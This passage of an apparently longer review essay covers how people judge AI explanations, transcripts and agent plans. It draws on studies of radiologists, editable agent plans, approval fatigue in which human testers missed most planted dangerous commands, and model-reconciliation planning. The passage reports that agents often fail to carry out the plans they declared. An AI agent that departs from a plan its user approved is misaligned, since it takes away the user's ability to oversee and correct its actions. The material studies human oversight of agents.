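|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Raw transcript | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the transcript | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, seeing the transcript raised people's acceptance of right answers by almost 15 percentage points and left their acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. By *d′*, these readers distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well as people who saw arguments on both sides. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that transcripts make people accept answers whether or not they are correct, and so are persuasive but not informative.

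Readers of the two-sided arguments accepted wrong answers least often, as one might hope, since those texts gave them something to object to. But each group had only 25 people, and the main text reports no significance tests. If every judgement were independent, the difference from showing the answer alone would have a p-value of about 0.3. Transcript readers still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. If the verification argument is right, none of these texts should help much here, and the results are roughly consistent with that.

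Which text is better also depends on how often the model is right. If it were right 85% of the time and people accepted answers at the same rates, transcript readers would judge 71% of answers correctly and readers of two-sided arguments 66%. Readers who accepted every answer would judge 85% correctly. Fok and Weld argue more generally that it is reasonable to follow whichever is more likely to be right, the person or the machine. For people who can't check an answer, the model's record on similar problems may be a better guide than its transcript.

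People were bad at telling whether a transcript had helped them. When they thought it had helped them see how the model reached its answer, they accepted 87% of answers and judged 56% correctly. When they thought it hadn't, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. They most often rated the one-sided argument helpful, although a different model had written it after the first model had answered. Auditors had similarly found justifications more persuasive than traces.

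The effect also varied with what people knew, which is the closest these studies come to testing whether a transcript suits its reader. Among people who said they might solve a problem given time, those with a transcript judged 62% of answers correctly, and those who saw only the answer judged 47% correctly. Among people who said they already knew the solution, accuracy was 64% with a transcript and 80% without. These subgroups are small, but a long transcript could plausibly distract someone who only needs to compare two answers.

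### Radiologists and step-by-step explanations

Experts should be better able to check a model's steps. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology*, had 101 radiologists diagnose 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. Some worked alone. Others saw output from GPT-4, an older model: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasons. The step-by-step reasons were an explanation of about 190 words that the researchers had requested, not a raw transcript.

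Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasons were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw its diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues say accuracy rose because the explanations helped physicians find and correct the model's errors.

But GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its steps, in 16 of the 20 cases compared with 15 when it gave only a brief answer. One more correct diagnosis could raise the radiologists' accuracy by as much as five percentage points. Spitzer and colleagues still found an advantage for the step-by-step reasons in a regression that adjusted for the model's correctness, but they found no significant advantage when they looked only at cases where the model's correctness was the same in every format.

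The radiologists' responses to the model's wrong diagnoses are the most direct test of whether they were finding errors. They followed 30% of the wrong diagnoses when they were given step-by-step reasons, and between 25% and 31% when they were given little or no explanation. The written steps did not help them reject more of the model's mistakes. They already rejected most of them, probably because they could examine the scans themselves.

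## Explaining an agent's plan before it acts

The radiologists could check each diagnosis against a scan. A person approving an agent's plan has no outcome to check yet, but can change the plan before the agent does any harm. That person also has more to check later, because the agent may not do what it proposed.

An agent here is a language model that acts through software tools, such as a web browser or a database. The model reads the task and writes a command, other software runs it, and the model reads the result before writing the next command. Many agents first write a plan and wait for the user to approve it. Some also pause for approval before particular actions.

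Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an agent to move the shop's order database to a new server. The agent proposes six steps:

1. Set up an empty database on the new server.
2. Halt new orders.
3. Copy the old database to the new server.
4. Compare the contents of the two databases.
5. Connect the shop to the new database and reopen it.
6. Delete the old database a week later.

The owner can see that the shop will close, but not why it has to.

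### When people edited an agent's plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people supervise an agent that presents this kind of plan. The 248 participants, recruited online, each worked through six simulated everyday tasks: exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The agent's plans for the first three tasks were flawed, and the other three were correct.

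There were four groups. One left everything to the agent. Another could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. A third could approve, correct or replace each action as the agent proposed it, and the fourth could do both. The table gives the share of tasks that ended with a correct result:

| Task | Agent alone | Edited the plan | Checked the actions | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
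| Currency (flawed plan) | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Alarms (correct plan) | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Trip to Japan (correct plan) | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

People's involvement made no significant difference overall, because it helped with some tasks and hurt others. The currency plan put two transactions into one step. The agent carried out only one action per step, so it missed a transaction unless somebody split the step, and few people did. The alarm plan needed no changes, and some people's edits made it worse. The trip plan was also correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and people could fix that only while the agent was acting.

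The agent sometimes failed even when its plan was good. The researchers gave their top rating to 717 plans, and the agent still got 235 of those tasks wrong (33%), nearly always because it entered a wrong detail or failed to produce a usable command.

He and colleagues conclude that taking part did not help people judge when to trust the agent, and they suggest that plausible plans misled them. This is hard to assess because the study asked people whether carrying out the plan would produce a correct outcome, but counted "yes" as a mistake whenever the plan fell short of the top rating. In the credit card task, the agent working alone succeeded 78% of the time from a flawed plan, so trusting that plan was usually reasonable. The currency task is clearer evidence, because the plan failed every time, yet between 80% and 89% of the people who couldn't edit it trusted it.

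The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which newer models far surpass, so its error rates are out of date. The experiment also tested control over a plan more than explanation of it, because the plans listed steps and details but gave few reasons. Participants could not return to the plan once the agent had started, so anyone who noticed the missing transaction then could not add it.

### Systems built around an editable plan

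Other designs let people change the plan at any time. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) describes a document editor in which a researcher and an agent share a plan for a task such as reviewing the literature. The researcher can take over a step, correct its output, and revise the remaining steps based on the results.

Sixteen researchers compared Cocoa with a chat window that used the same agent. They rated Cocoa easier to steer towards something helpful (a median of 4 out of 5, versus 3 for the chat window), but the two systems did not differ significantly in ease of use or usefulness. Participants edited about a third of the steps they completed (28 of 86). The chat window displayed no editable plan, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of seeing a plan from the benefit of revising it midway.

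*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that waits for the user to accept its plan and asks again if it needs a new one. On a set of research questions, its success rate rose from 30.3% to 51.9% when it could consult a simulated user. But the simulated user was another language model, which had a human-written plan for each question and supplied the final answer in 18% of the tasks. The result shows that good outside information helps an agent, but not that people would provide such information after reading its plans.

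Twelve people also tried the system. They often edited plans to add preferences the agent couldn't have known, but they were less consistent about checking the agent's work. One said "I'm just gonna trust it" after noticing that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website.

More powerful editing tools did not solve this problem. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, He, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 13 people faulty plans drawn as diagrams of linked steps. Some of the editing tools let them select part of a plan for the model to rewrite, or merge and split steps automatically. These tools saved effort, but people produced slightly better plans with the basic tools. They checked intermediate results carefully at first, but as they tired, they accepted output that merely looked plausible.

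### From an approved plan to approved actions

An agent can also depart from a plan the user has approved. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had agents write plans and then checked whether the agents completed the steps in order, allowing extra actions in between. The agents did so in 12% to 68% of runs, depending on the model and the type of task. They followed long plans least often. On one set of web tasks, the model Qwen3.6 followed 59% of its plans with four or five steps, but only 5% of those with more than ten.

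Some of these departures may have been sensible responses to new information. But in the shop, an agent that copied the database before halting orders would have abandoned the step that made its plan safe. Oota and colleagues also tested software that forced the agent to keep to the type of plan it had declared. Success on simulated navigation tasks rose from 48% to 92%, although one version tried several plans and kept the best, which may account for part of the gain.

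Another safeguard is to ask the user before each risky action. Magentic-UI asks before actions that are always irreversible, lets a language model decide whether to ask about those that are possibly irreversible, and carries out those that never are without asking. Several of the twelve study participants saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping basket but wanted to approve payments.

When an agent asks for approval too often, people stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this as approval fatigue among users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which by default asked before running commands or changing files. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. That rate alone is weak evidence that users have stopped reading, since most of the commands are probably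 safe.

A test with planted dangerous commands is more informative. According to Hyrax, a website that summarised Anthropic's data, human testers caught 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%), while an automatic classifier caught 89%. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more approval requests. Anthropic published the comparison to support replacing most of these requests with automatic checks, so independent confirmation would be useful.

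In the same data, users reject 39% of plans, and Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully. They may, but a user may also reject a plan without noticing an error, because they want something different, as Magentic-UI's users often did. The rejection rate also doesn't measure how many bad plans users approve.

### Four answers for the shop's owner

If the owner asks why the shop has to close, the agent could answer with a trace of which steps depend on others, a strategy like NEOMYCIN's, or a justification like XPLAIN's. If the owner had written a plan first, the agent could criticise that instead. The owner might plan to halt orders, copy the database, delete the old one to save a hosting fee, and then reopen.

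| Answer | What the owner reads | What the owner can check first | What to compare with the log afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | Step 3 requires step 2. | whether the plan has the steps in that order | when orders stopped and when copying began |
| Strategy | Irreversible steps come last. | whether any earlier step would be hard to undo | whether the agent finished comparing the databases before deleting one |
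| Justification | Copying takes 40 minutes. At 3 orders a minute, the new database would miss 120 orders. | the sales figures, and the time a trial copy takes | how long copying took, and whether any orders arrived during it |
| Critique | Your plan deletes the old database before the shop has used the new one, so you have no way back if it fails. | whether a backup exists that the agent doesn't know about | whether the old database still existed when the shop reopened |

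The trace is accurate, but an owner who doubts that copying requires closing the shop learns nothing from it. The justification gives the reason and also suggests closing at a quieter time. Closing for 40 minutes at this rate would turn away up to 120 orders, some of which customers might never place again. If the shop receives only one order every five minutes at 4 a.m., closing then would affect about eight.

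The strategy lets the owner find a weakness in the agent's plan. Step 5 is harder to reverse than it looks, because once the shop reopens, new orders go only into the new database. If that database failed two days later, the old one would lack two days of orders. Reversing the step therefore requires regular copies of new orders as well as the old database.

The owner can examine all of this without knowing how the model made its plan. To check what the agent did, the owner needs a log. The software tools should write it, because a summary by the model could repeat the plan instead of reporting the actions.

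Even an accurate log may not be enough. If the agent's command to halt orders closes the website but the shop's phone app keeps accepting them, the log would still show a successful halt followed by a copy, as planned. The owner would find the problem by checking the old database for orders placed after the copy began. The agent should find them too in step 4, but only if it compares the orders themselves and doesn't just confirm that copying finished.

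### Explanation as model reconciliation

Automated planning uses explicit models to find sequences of actions, and researchers in the field have described what the owner needs more formally. A planning model lists the starting conditions, the goal, and each possible action with its requirements, effects and cost. An optimal plan reaches the goal at the lowest cost.

In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) objected that planning programs explained their plans only in terms of their own models of the task, so a person with a different model might still find the plan strange. They proposed model reconciliation, in which the program explains a plan by giving the smallest correction to the person's model that makes the plan optimal in the corrected model.

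Let *H* be the person's model, *E* a set of corrections taken from the program's model, and *π* the proposed plan. The program looks for the smallest *E* for which:

cost of *π* in (*H* + *E*) = lowest cost of any plan that reaches the goal in (*H* + *E*)

For the shop, let the cost be the number of steps, and let the goal require every order to be in the new database. The owner and the agent agree that the other five steps are necessary. They disagree about two facts:

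- The owner thinks that copying also transfers orders placed while it runs, but it doesn't.
- The owner thinks that copying takes 10 minutes, but it takes 40.

In the owner's model, halting orders is a wasted step, so a five-step plan is best. Correcting only the first belief makes the six-step plan the shortest that works, because the five-step plan would then lose orders. The smallest explanation leaves out the second fact because it doesn't affect which plan is optimal, but the owner would want to know it before deciding when to close the shop.

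Several corrections may also tie for smallest, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that people value some of them more than others, even when they are equivalent in theory. The definition also assumes that the program's model is correct. If the database software could in fact transfer orders as they arrived, this method would lead the owner to give up a true belief. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this by letting the person and the machine correct each other.

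The evidence from user studies is encouraging but limited. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) reports that in studies that displayed planning problems on maps, people understood the explanations and thought them necessary. Those studies used conventional planners, whose models other software can read.

A language model has no such explicit model. It may write that copying requires a halt, but it keeps no list of actions, requirements and costs to compare with the owner's beliefs. Its plan also isn't guaranteed to be optimal, or even to work, so a program can't check the condition in the formula. The owner's model is usually unknown too. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls it unrealistic to assume that a robot knows this model, since people would find it tedious to describe everything they believe.

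That work instead uses a language model to predict, from the user's question and the robot's data, where the two models differ. *LLMs as Planning Formalizers* (2025) favours having language models write explicit planning models for conventional planners to solve. This would make reconciliation possible again, but someone would have to check that the written model fits the shop. If the model omitted the phone app, the shop could lose orders by following a plan that the planner had proved optimal.

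The agent could also compare its plan with an alternative the owner suggests. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) turns a question such as "Why not stay open during the copy?" into an extra constraint on the planner. The planner might then add a second, shorter copy to collect the orders placed during the first. The owner could compare the two plans without having to describe their own beliefs.

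### Remedies tested and remedies proposed

Researchers have tested shared control on agents more directly than any other remedy proposed for expert systems. Woods wanted people to take part in solving the problem, and participants in the experiments on editable plans could do that. They valued the role, but it didn't reliably improve their results.

Stated reasons and dialogue have been tested less thoroughly. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) reports early trials of an agent that explained each step. Participants liked the explanations but often found them insufficient, for instance because the agent did not explain why it chose one option over others. Three wanted to ask follow-up questions. This shows that agents' users want what PEA offered, but not that dialogue would improve their decisions.

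There is some evidence that explanations help with conventional planners. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) cites an earlier study in which explanations of conflicting goals worked better than no explanation. The paper itself adds a conversational interface to a formal planner. Language models translate the questions, and the planner produces the answers.

Strategic explanation is still only a proposal for agents. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer reversible actions and explain why a step is appropriate, which would cover much of the shop's strategy. The kind of recorded justification XPLAIN used would be harder to provide. A language model keeps no record of how it derived each step, so any reason it writes beside a step may be a reconstruction.

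These studies of agents also didn't test critiquing, because the program made the first plan in all of them. The flight-planning experiment gives some reason to try having the person plan first, but it also shows a risk, since pilots working by hand missed a faster route.

To compare these remedies, researchers would need to keep the plan the same and vary only the explanation. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) uses a similar design to study requests for approval, with 80 volunteers and four displays. Two displays contain the same facts, one arranged by time and the other by the combined consequences of the agent's actions. For the shop, researchers could give some owners the trace and others the justification, plant a mistake in half the plans, and count the orders each group lost.
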